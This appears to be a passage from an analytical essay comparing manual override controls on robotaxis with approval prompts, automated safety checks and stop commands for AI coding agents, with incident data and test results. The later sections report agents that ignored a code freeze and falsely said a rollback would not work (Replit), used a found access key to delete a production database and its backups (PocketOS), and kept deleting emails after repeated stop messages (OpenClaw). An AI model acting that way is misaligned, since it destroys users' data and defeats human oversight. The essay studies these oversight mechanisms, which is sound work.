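| Needless or malicious presses per trip | Unknown | |
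| Share of those presses that injure someone | Unknown | |

Multiplying the three known values gives about 0.05 per million miles, which means an occupied Waymo has an injury crash for which its ADS may be mainly to blame roughly once every 20 million miles. Even if passengers never looked away, they could prevent at most about that many injury crashes by correcting the car's errors.

If they prevented one in ten of these crashes, the pedal would prevent one injury crash per 200 million miles. If half of those miles carry passengers and an average trip is five miles, that is one crash prevented per 20 million trips.

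Suppose one needless press in 1,000 causes an injury crash, usually because a vehicle behind hits the robotaxi. The pedal would do more harm than good if passengers pressed it needlessly more than once in 20,000 trips. With bags, children and drunk riders in the cabin, needless presses seem quite likely to be that frequent. For an ADS as good as Waymo's, the safety argument against a working brake pedal is therefore probably right.

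If a less capable ADS caused ten times as many injury crashes, passengers could press the pedal needlessly once every 2,000 trips before it did more harm than good. If passengers also prevented only one in 100 of those crashes instead of one in ten, the threshold would return to one needless press every 20,000 trips. The company whose ADS has the worst safety record therefore has the weakest case for removing the pedal, though it may have just as much to gain financially.

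The estimate is rough. The 16% comes from only ten crashes that met a police-reporting standard, not all of which caused injuries. The calculation also omits failures not yet seen in the data, such as a faulty update that affects every car at once. A company could reduce the uncertainty on a test track by giving passengers a working brake, exposing them to both staged driving errors and harmless surprises, and recording when passengers use the brake.

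### How far the argument reaches

A stop button that only signals the ADS to pull over would be worth having at a much higher rate of misuse than a pedal would. Suppose the button prevented as many injuries as the pedal in the example, mostly through quicker help in medical emergencies and cabin fires, and that one needless press in a million injured someone. It would be worth having unless passengers pressed it needlessly more than once every 20 trips. These figures are illustrative, but they would have to change a great deal before human error justified leaving the button out.

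Passengers may use emergency stops too little. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI (2026)* argues that people avoid them because a shutdown can be costly and restarting slow. It proposes a separate control that briefly interrupts the automation and lets it resume easily. A robotaxi could pull over, ask what is wrong and continue the trip if the passenger says all is well. Penalties for deliberate misuse are an alternative to removing the controls. British trains still have alarms, and *The Law of Stop* notes that using one without reasonable cause is still an offense.

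Human error is a bigger problem for proposals to give passengers direct control of the brakes. *Comments on Modernization of FMVSS No 135* (AAMVA, 2026) asks for internal braking controls that take priority in an emergency. The car can't easily distinguish a real emergency from a false alarm, so such a control would also let a frightened or drunk passenger override an ADS that was driving correctly. The proposal needs a way to limit that risk, such as a cover over the control or a short delay, although a delay would make the control less useful in traffic.

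A company worried about passengers steering can lock the wheel while the ADS drives, as Ford proposed. If the lockout is reliable, a passenger who grabs the wheel can't steer the car into traffic, and staff or responders can still use the wheel after the car stops. A company that removes the wheel instead needs a further reason, such as cost, cabin space or evidence that the lockout might fail. People's slowness to take over at speed is not such a reason, because a firefighter moving a stopped robotaxi at walking pace has time to look around first.

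## When the automation stops and nobody aboard can drive

One argument for keeping a steering wheel and pedals as a last resort is that designers can't foresee every failure. If an automated driving system (ADS) fails in a way nobody planned for, the automatic safeguards may fail too, and someone on the spot should then be able to take charge. On this view, these controls could be worth having even if people needed them on only one trip in ten million, because nothing else would work on that trip.

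A manual control helps in an unforeseen failure only if somebody there can use it and the control still works. In a robotaxi, the only person there may be a passenger in the back seat or a police officer, or there may be nobody at all. A steering wheel that sends its signals through the same computer as the ADS is useless if that computer has failed.

### What a company provides instead

The automated driving system (ADS) normally acts first by performing a minimal risk maneuver that ends in a stop. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for commercial service, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require companies to explain how a car will stop safely after a dangerous failure and, where practicable, move out of the traffic lanes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a "minimal risk condition" does not necessarily carry the lowest possible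 risk.

A passenger can press a button to request a stop or call the company. The company may also provide remote assistance, in which a worker looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. In remote driving, the worker instead steers and brakes over the network.

Remote driving suits low speeds much better than high ones. If a command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, a car at 6 km/h (about 4 mph) moves 33 centimeters in the meantime, but a car at 50 km/h (31 mph) moves 2.8 meters. NHTSA allowed remote driving in Zoox's 2025 demonstration program only for short tasks such as recovering or repositioning a vehicle.

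If none of this gets the car moving, the company sends a crew or a tow truck.

| Substitute for a driver | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk maneuver | Power, brakes, steering, a correct view of the scene | The car stops in traffic or moves when it should stay still |
| Stop or call button | A passenger who can find it; a working ADS or phone link | The car can't respond, or nobody answers |
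| Remote assistance | Network, cameras, enough staff, a working ADS | Requests pile up, or staff misread the scene |
| Remote driving | A fast and steady network, power, brakes, steering | Commands arrive late or not at all |
| Roadside crew | Staff nearby, passable roads, equipment to move the car | Traffic blocks the crew, or too many cars need help |
| Towing | A truck, room to work, instructions for that vehicle | The truck can't reach the car or takes too long |

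Having several substitutes helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose remote help is unavailable in 1 emergency out of 100, and a crew is unavailable in 1 out of 20. If the failures are unrelated, both will be unavailable in 1 emergency out of 2,000. But if the same event, such as an earthquake, cuts off remote help and keeps crews away, both could be unavailable in as many as 1 out of 100. California requires a redundant communications network, which protects against the loss of one connection but doesn't supply more staff or clear the roads.

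### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped, then started moving again about a twentieth of a second later.

The ADS had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 meters) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It stopped again because the ADS detected a slipping wheel, not a person underneath. If the ADS had not detected the slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 meters).

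Koopman reconstructed this sequence from two reports Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from engineers. The engineers identified no hardware or software fault. Cruise staff used terms like "insane hypothetical" for the idea that the automated driving system should have tracked the pedestrian through such a collision. The case is good evidence that designers will miss some dangerous situations, and it shows that a safety maneuver can itself cause harm.

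Remote assistance came too late to prevent the dragging. Staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, quotes one worker's recollection that the car "was already pulling over to the side". The ADS didn't need their permission to move. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called 911, and a bystander made the call. The remote link became useful about eight minutes after the crash, when emergency crews used it to ask Cruise to keep the car still. Cruise's own field staff arrived after 10 to 15 minutes.

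A person in the driver's seat could have helped by braking. The car was empty, but it was a Chevrolet Bolt, according to The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024), and so based on a conventional model with a wheel and pedals. Braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have avoided it, but that is very little time for a person to notice the danger and react. The dragging would have been easier to interrupt. Someone who braked 2.7 seconds after the impact, roughly the average response time in takeover studies, would have done so less than a second after the car moved off and about six seconds before it stopped.

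Koopman argues that a trained safety supervisor aboard could have prevented the dragging and that Cruise had removed its supervisors too early. This argument supports putting an employee in the car much more than it supports putting pedals in a car without one. A "pull over" button for passengers would not have helped, because the car was already pulling over. The passenger would have needed a button that stopped the car where it was.

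Cruise could also have programmed the car to stay still after a collision until a person had looked at the scene. Koopman recommends a brief wait like this, which would have protected the pedestrian even with nobody aboard. However, more cars would block traffic after minor bumps. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stalled robotaxis may have encouraged designers to make them clear the road quickly.

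### Many cars stop at once

On December 20, 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Confirmation requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

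Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended rides, and its fleet was back on the roads by Sunday afternoon (Mission Local, 2025). *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) cites at least one city official who said the stalled cars had impeded emergency vehicles. According to a Stanford CIS blog post, some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff might then have to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if their software treats each car separately.

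Cruise's 2023 disclosures show how quickly a backlog can form. The company said remote staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time, and it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At 3%, a group of 20 cars needs an average of 60% of one assistant's time. If requests triple, the group produces 1.8 minutes of work every minute. After ten minutes, the assistant has eight minutes of work waiting, and after an hour, 48 minutes. Waymo's staffing and workload may be quite different, but any company that staffs for ordinary days will have this problem if most of its cars need help at the same time.

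Waymo's cars had steering wheels, and a sober, licensed passenger could probably have moved many of them off the road. But passengers may not sit in the driver's seat, some can't drive, and some cars were empty. Police officers or Waymo staff could have driven the cars manually, but only one at a time.

Waymo chose to reduce the demand for human help by giving its cars information about power failures, so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the confirmation checks Waymo had added as a precaution. Whether the change is safe depends on how often remote workers stopped a car from making a mistake, and Waymo's account does not include that figure.

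A blackout is also milder than some disasters, since remote workers could still communicate with the cars. An earthquake could knock out the data network as well as the traffic lights, and keep crews from driving to the cars. Koopman told reporters that regulators should now require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

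Robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go began stopping in Wuhan, China, at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police blamed a suspected system failure and said nobody was hurt, though Caixin also mentions minor collisions. GDN Online reports that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more.

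The substitutes for a driver then failed one after another. A screen in one car displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, according to The Republic. The passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. A man named Lu spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while large trucks sped past on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a video in which the car's calls for help repeatedly disconnected.

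The doors opened, but some of these passengers were afraid to get out because of the traffic. A stop button would not have helped them either. They needed somebody to move the car out of the traffic or protect it until they could leave.

Some of the stalled cars may have had a steering wheel, which is optional on Baidu's RT6. It would have helped only if the steering, brakes and motor still responded to the driver. Even then, pulling away from a standstill among fast trucks at night would be hard for a passenger who had never driven the car and had not expected to. A police officer could have held back the traffic and moved the car slowly to the nearest safe place. At 6 km/h, the car would travel 100 meters in one minute.

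Wuhan is therefore the strongest of these cases for a manual recovery control, because passengers were in danger for a long time and a simple movement of the car could have ended the danger. China's government seems to have regarded the outage as more than a local problem. It suspended new licenses for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

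### Heavy smoke

Zoox's software recall over heavy smoke, in July 2026, followed trouble with a single vehicle, Transport Topics reports.

NHTSA's terms for Zoox's demonstration program already barred the vehicles from operating in heavy smoke. Such a limit works well for a forecast storm, because the company can keep its cars parked, but a fire can start while a car is driving down the street. The ADS then has to recognize the smoke and choose whether to stop, turn back or go on.

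A passenger with a steering wheel might not have done much better, because smoke hides the road from people too. But the passenger might have realized sooner that a fire was ahead and asked the car to stop or turn around. A firefighter at the scene could have used a control to move the car away from hoses and trucks. The recall is some evidence for including a call button and access for emergency responders, but little evidence for letting passengers steer.

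### How a fire crew moves the car

Emergency responders have complained about robotaxis for years. Phil Ting, the California legislator behind a 2024 law on driverless cars, cited cars that had impeded fire trucks and driven into crime scenes, according to Land Line. In August 2023, a passenger in a Cruise robotaxi was injured when the car collided with a fire truck. A California Assembly committee analysis quotes a complaint from San Francisco that reported failures were concentrated in places such as downtown streets, intersections and streets with public transit. A car that stalls there can delay far more people than one that stalls in a quiet suburb.

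If the car has a steering wheel, a firefighter must get in, make sure the ADS is off and drive the car away. Responders in Austin did this when a stalled robotaxi blocked an ambulance. Firefighters need some training to do this, because the car might otherwise start moving by itself while they are getting in. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders worldwide.

If the car has no steering wheel, a firefighter who needs to move it first has to contact the company. A remote worker may be able to drive the car or get its automated driving system to move it. If not, the firefighter waits for a crew or has the car towed. The 2025 demonstration terms required Zoox's vehicles to be movable in automated or manual mode and its field staff to have a way to take control of them, but a firefighter may not have the equipment to do so.

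NHTSA also required Zoox to report each time a vehicle was stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and needed outside help. Counting these incidents is sensible because even a delay that is short for a commuter can be long for an ambulance.

Responders also need to know whether a stopped car will stay stopped. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) says that the front and rear of its two-way robotaxi look identical, so someone beside it can't tell from its shape which way it will move. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, said California's DMV made emergency work more dangerous by dropping a proposed requirement for an indicator, readable from outside, to show responders when a car would remain stopped. Such an indicator would be useful in cars with or without a steering wheel.

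### California requires access only if there is an override

California's law on emergency access took effect on July 1, 2026. Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024) gives the text, which applies to companies whose cars run without a human operator aboard. Its main requirements for ordinary robotaxis are:

- A remote worker must answer the company's emergency phone line within 30 seconds.
- Responders near the car must be able to reach a remote worker within 30 seconds through a voice device on the vehicle.
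- The remote worker must be able to immobilize the car, let a responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs.
- The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes of an official message.
- If a car has an override system that lets someone present move it, the company must give police and firefighters access and training.

The last requirement doesn't make a company install an override. The California DMV's press release announcing the new rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" among the requirements without mentioning this limit, so a reader could easily conclude that every driverless car in California must have a manual override.

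The California DMV first proposed a broader duty. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that makers of purpose-built vehicles doubted they could comply because their cars have no manual controls. Other commenters feared that published instructions for overriding a car would lead to misuse. Commenters also argued that vehicle design was a matter for NHTSA and that the proposal went beyond the state law. The DMV accepted that it had to match the law and limited the duty to cars "equipped with an override system".

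The legal reasoning is sound, since the legislature had included the same condition. But a company can therefore avoid the duty by leaving out the equipment. A company that fits an override must train responders to use it and keep the training current, while a competitor without one has no such expense. NHTSA's proposed exceptions for cars without driving controls create a similar incentive.

The change also affects what happens when remote help fails. The marked-up draft from California DMV (2026) indicates that the agency had wanted companies to tell responders how to move a car if they could not reach remote staff. The revised wording requires those instructions only if the car has an override. For other cars, companies must still explain how to tow them, but responders who need a car moved quickly depend mainly on the remote link. This is a serious gap in the rules, because responders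 need a last resort partly in case that link fails.

At the industry's request, the DMV dropped another useful requirement, which would have made companies state how many people they have available to retrieve stopped cars, where those people are and how long they take to arrive. The DMV agreed that these details change with operations and said it could ask about particular incidents later. Companies must report when a driverless car becomes immobilized. Those reports will help officials find a staff shortage after it has caused trouble, but staffing figures could have warned them beforehand.

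### Why remote help may still be better than a passenger

Companies have a good reply to much of the last-resort argument. They can choose and train remote assistants, and make sure they are awake and sober. NHTSA requires such training for Zoox's remote staff and requires them to be based in the United States, according to Carscoops, citing Reuters. Remote staff can help when the passenger is a child or blind, or when the car is empty, and a steering wheel would be no use in those cases. They can also see through several cameras, while a passenger in the back may see very little of the road.

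Remote assistance doesn't usually require fast reactions, because the car can stop and wait for an answer. A passenger who has to take over at speed doesn't have that time. A backup computer or a second braking circuit can respond faster than any person. For an ordinary breakdown, these systems will probably do better than an untrained passenger, so a company is right to spend money on them first.

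Even a highly skilled remote worker may be unable to help if the connection is down or 50 other cars are ahead in the queue. A passenger or firefighter at the scene can still see that the car is blocking an ambulance.

Average reliability figures can hide this weakness. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis working 55 hours a week operates for about 2.9 million hours a year. If 100 of them get stuck for two hours each and block the same city on the same night, the company loses 200 hours, or 0.007% of the total. It could still truthfully report that its fleet was available more than 99.99% of the time.

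A company can deal with these rare events without giving passengers a steering wheel. Besides an independent emergency stop, it could fit a low-speed recovery control that trained responders can use without contacting the company. A lock, a speed limit of 6 km/h and a record of each use would reduce the risk of theft or pranks. The control would need its own path to the motor, steering and brakes so that it still worked if the automated driving system failed.

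Regulators could test whether such a control is good enough by stopping a car in a closed lane, disconnecting it from the network, disabling its ADS and timing how long an ordinary fire crew takes to clear the lane. Running the same test on a car with a steering wheel would show how much time, if any, the crew loses without one.

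## AI agents: approving, stopping and undoing

Makers of AI agents are also cutting back on manual approval prompts. In 2026 Anthropic and Cursor, whose coding agents write and run software, stopped using them as their standard safeguard. An automated check now decides whether most risky actions go ahead, and the user answers only a few prompts.

Both companies argue that constant prompts slow people down and offer poor protection because people stop reading them. This is a version of the human-error argument for robotaxis. But Anthropic has published a test of how well people do with the prompts and how well the replacement does. No robotaxi company appears to have published a comparable test.

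Most of the data comes from coding agents, because programmers adopted agents early. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public API, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

### What each control does

| Control | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The agent waits until the user allows an action | The user approves without reading |
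| Permission list | Rules let certain actions run without a prompt, or block them | A rule covers more than the user realizes |
| Interruption | The user halts the agent in the middle of a task | The damage is already done, or the message has no effect |
| Takeover | The user stops the agent and finishes the task by hand | The user doesn't know what the agent has changed |
| Undo and backup | The user restores an earlier version | The agent deletes the backup too, or the action can't be reversed |
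| Route to an employee | A customer reaches a person at the company that runs the agent | Nobody answers, or the employee can't reverse the action |

OpenAI limits Codex, its coding agent, in two ways. A sandbox, or restricted environment, limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. An approval policy determines when the agent must ask for permission. OpenAI lists three common policies: ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only before going beyond the sandbox, or never ask. The user answers these requests by default but can delegate them to a second AI agent. Even then, when Codex operates other apps on a computer, requests for access to them go to the user.

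Cursor's *Run Modes* listed three settings as of November 2026. "Auto-review" uses the automated check, "Allowlist" lets only listed or sandboxed actions run without a prompt, and "Run Everything" never prompts. Cursor withdrew a fourth setting, "Ask Every Time", from new users on May 22 and made Auto-review the recommended default a week later. Users can still get a prompt for every action by choosing Allowlist and leaving the list empty. Cursor's cloud agents, which run on separate machines, never prompt for approval.

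Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI each have a switch that approves every action the agent proposes. Docker's *YOLO Mode*, named after the community's nickname for this practice, recommends it only in an isolated environment without real passwords. The advice is sound, although Docker sells tools for creating such environments.

Permission lists can be much broader than they look. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a sizable minority of its own staff using that rule.

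Users interrupt agents mostly to steer them. In 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Users also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), or because they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how much harm users prevent.

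Being able to reach an employee matters most to people who didn't choose the agent. If an airline's agent refuses a customer a refund, the customer sees no approval prompts and can't change the agent's settings. Help from an employee, like remote assistance for a robotaxi, depends on how many people are on duty and what they have the power to do.

### The case against constant prompts

The first argument for removing approval prompts is that they take up users' time. When Anthropic introduced its automated check in March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file change and every command. This meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away, as *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Trębacz and colleagues make the same complaint about Codex, which could stop every few minutes to ask about something as routine as loading Google's home page.

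The companies also have evidence that approval prompts push users toward less safe settings. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Without an automated check, these users may run the agent with no check at all.

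Companies have a commercial interest in fewer approval prompts, because an agent that can run for hours is more useful and probably does more paid work. Anthropic says that people on business plans who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't, but they chose the setting and may have been more productive anyway. Unlike a carmaker, which saves money on parts by leaving out a pedal, Anthropic pays to replace the prompt, because it stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the extra computing that the check needs.

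Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and the company's August figures put the rate at 97%. These approval rates are the best-known figures in the argument, but they are weaker evidence of inattention than they seem, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of proposed actions if only one in 1,000 were harmful. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, and nobody attributes that rate to inattention.

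Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Many of these users must prefer another approach rather than fear harm. But the rejections suggest that people read approval requests when the requests are rare and the answer matters to them.

### A test with 1,053 people

A better way to measure attention is to show people a dangerous command and see whether they approve it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage.

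The testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People also got worse as they saw more prompts, rejecting about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Asking the testers about every action added almost nothing to the automated check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both safeguards would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

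The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no files of their own to lose, so programmers guarding a real database might do better. Anthropic, which sells the product, also designed the study. But even people who caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers would still have missed about 59% of them.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing because users chose their own settings. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But someone working on a live customer database may keep manual approval, as Anthropic recommends, because mistakes there can do serious damage. Manual sessions could then contain more serious harm even if the approval prompts worked well.

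### Two hundred prompts a day

If a programmer gets 200 prompts a day and one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, the programmer will see one harmful action every five working days, or 50 in a 250-day working year.

| Reviewer | Share caught | Caught per year | Missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Person, average in Anthropic's study | 13.6% | 6.8 | 43.2 |
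| Person early in a session | 17% | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Fairly attentive person (assumed) | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Automated check, tested on real mistakes by the agent | 83% | 41.5 | 8.5 |
| Automated check, tested on the commands in the study | 89% | 44.5 | 5.5 |
| Very careful person (assumed) | 95% | 47.5 | 2.5 |

In a long session with 200 approval prompts, most arrive after the programmer's attention has faded. If 50 harmful actions are spread evenly across the prompts, and the programmer catches 17% of those in the first 50 prompts and 5% of those in the other 150, the programmer catches 4 of the 50 harmful actions, or 8%.

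Quick clicking also takes more time per harmful action caught than careful review. At five seconds each, 50,000 prompts take about 69 hours a year, or 17 hours for every harmful action caught. A very careful person who spends 30 seconds on each prompt needs about 9 hours per harmful action caught, but few people would keep up the 100 minutes of review this requires every day.

The prompts could instead be limited to irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of agent activity appeared to be irreversible. If the same share held for these 200 actions, the programmer would see one or two prompts a day. Spending 30 seconds on each would take less than a minute a day on average.

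It is hard to know which actions are irreversible. Anthropic's 0.8% figure is an AI model's estimate based on individual actions, and the model often couldn't see the wider system. For example, deleting a database can be undone if a good backup exists, but not if the same command also deletes the backup.

### Sandboxes and automated checks

A sandbox reduces the number of decisions that anyone has to make. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI:

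- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review.
- 720 needed to go outside it, and each would have produced a prompt under manual approval.
- The automated reviewer allowed 713 of these and denied 7.
- After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. It stopped to ask the user about the other 3.

The user therefore gets 3 prompts instead of 720. At that rate, the programmer with 200 prompts a day would get about one a day. In its account of how it runs Codex, OpenAI says it also limits its own staff to sandboxed settings and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar web domain.

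Anthropic's check is a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. It doesn't examine read-only actions or edits to files in the user's project. For everything else, it reads the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanation, which might be persuasive but wrong. A blocked agent can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

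Even here, Anthropic traded some safety for fewer interruptions. The check begins with a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking. On its own, the filter stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower second review of the actions it flags cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. For the programmer with 200 actions a day, the second review would avoid about 16 false alarms a day and let through about 5 more harmful actions a year.

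Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

| System | Harmful actions missed | Actions blocked in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commands from the study | 11% | |
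| Anthropic, real mistakes by the agent | 17% | 0.4% of harmless actions |
| OpenAI, artificial test cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Cursor | Not published | About 4% of reviewed actions |

The companies used different tests, so readers can't use these figures to rank the products. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Cursor's figure, from Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, includes justified blocks. About 7% of chats with Cursor's check switched on are interrupted at least once.

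The makers don't present these checks as complete protection. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes the feature as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary." Anthropic says its classifier doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Willison, an independent programmer who writes about AI, agrees that the check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that an 11% miss rate still leaves a real risk.

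Anthropic exempts changes inside a project from the check partly because programmers can review and reverse them later. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written code changes that GitHub projects accepted in May and June 2026, excluding personal projects with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's version of likes). It found no human reviewer on 44.3% of them. The programmer who submitted a change may have read it first, but a company that drops early checks because it expects a later review should find out whether that review happens.

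### A box that was already ticked

Cursor moved many existing users to its automated check through the approval prompt. From June 2026, the prompt included a pre-ticked box labeled "Enable Auto-review". A user who clicked "Run" without unticking it approved the command and also turned on Auto-review for later commands.

One customer had deliberately chosen Allowlist and watched the agent's commands closely. In a bug report titled *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, the customer describes changing the setting back at least ten times and says that a command that ran without approval deleted a database. Cursor staff replied that the ticked box had been changing the setting. One of them defended the design, saying that the automated check is safer for most people who simply click "Run" on every command.

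That may well be true of most people, but this customer says they read the prompts and had picked a setting to suit. Replying to another complaint, by Paul_Boudreaux in *Run mode not respected*, Cursor staff called the box an "intentional nudge" and accepted that it wasn't clear enough about consent.

Anthropic handled the same change more carefully. Claude Code users who had already set a different default might be asked once whether they wanted to switch, and those with a fixed default saw no change. Both companies wanted people to use the new check, so the ticked box wasn't needed for that.

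*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as something designers can set separately from ability, so even a highly capable agent can ask for approval by default.

### Replit: an undo the user didn't trust

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Evidently nothing outside the agent enforced the freeze.

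The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes. A user who had believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. The interface should therefore show what the user can restore, independently of what the agent says.

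Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback. It also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. Separating the databases is probably the most useful of these changes, since it works even if the agent ignores an instruction and the user isn't watching.

### OpenClaw: a stop command with the wrong words

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions by chat. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for permission before acting. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*).

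Yue's real inbox was much larger. The conversation became too long for the model, so the software compressed the earlier part, and Yue says the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting emails. In the chat reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while the deletions continued. Yue couldn't stop the agent from a phone and had to run to the computer.

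OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them.

OpenClaw had a stop command, but it seems to have recognized only certain words sent on their own. Its tests had covered single words such as "stop", "abort" and "wait". Within days, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* (OpenClaw, 2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", along with stop words in other languages. A plain "stop" might have worked when Yue's longer messages didn't.

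No list of stop phrases will cover everything a frightened person might type. A stop button avoids this problem if it halts the program running the agent instead of sending the model another message to interpret. The motor relay on the OpenPodcar2 research vehicle works on the same principle.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a login problem during a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The agent found an access key in local files and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The volume held the live database and recent backups. A single request deleted everything in nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

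The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the data was eventually recoverable, but cautions that part of the story comes from the agent's own explanation. Cursor's automated check played no part because it launched about a month later.

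A stop button would have been almost useless here, because nobody could have noticed the problem and reacted in nine seconds. An approval prompt could have helped if somebody had read it. Railway's remedy was to delay deletions, which gives people time to notice a mistake by an agent or an employee without interrupting anyone's work.

Backups work best where the agent can't reach them. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that on November 4, 2026, Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes after being asked to renumber pages. Baude recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach. Cross also describes a September case in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to change only a test copy.

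Some losses are permanent, or at least very expensive to reverse. An AI agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season of television weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

### How far the parallel with cars goes

The arguments for removing approval prompts and brake pedals are similar. Users rarely need either control to prevent harm, and people who rarely need a control pay little attention. Companies also expect to gain from removing them, through cheaper cars or agents that can work longer.

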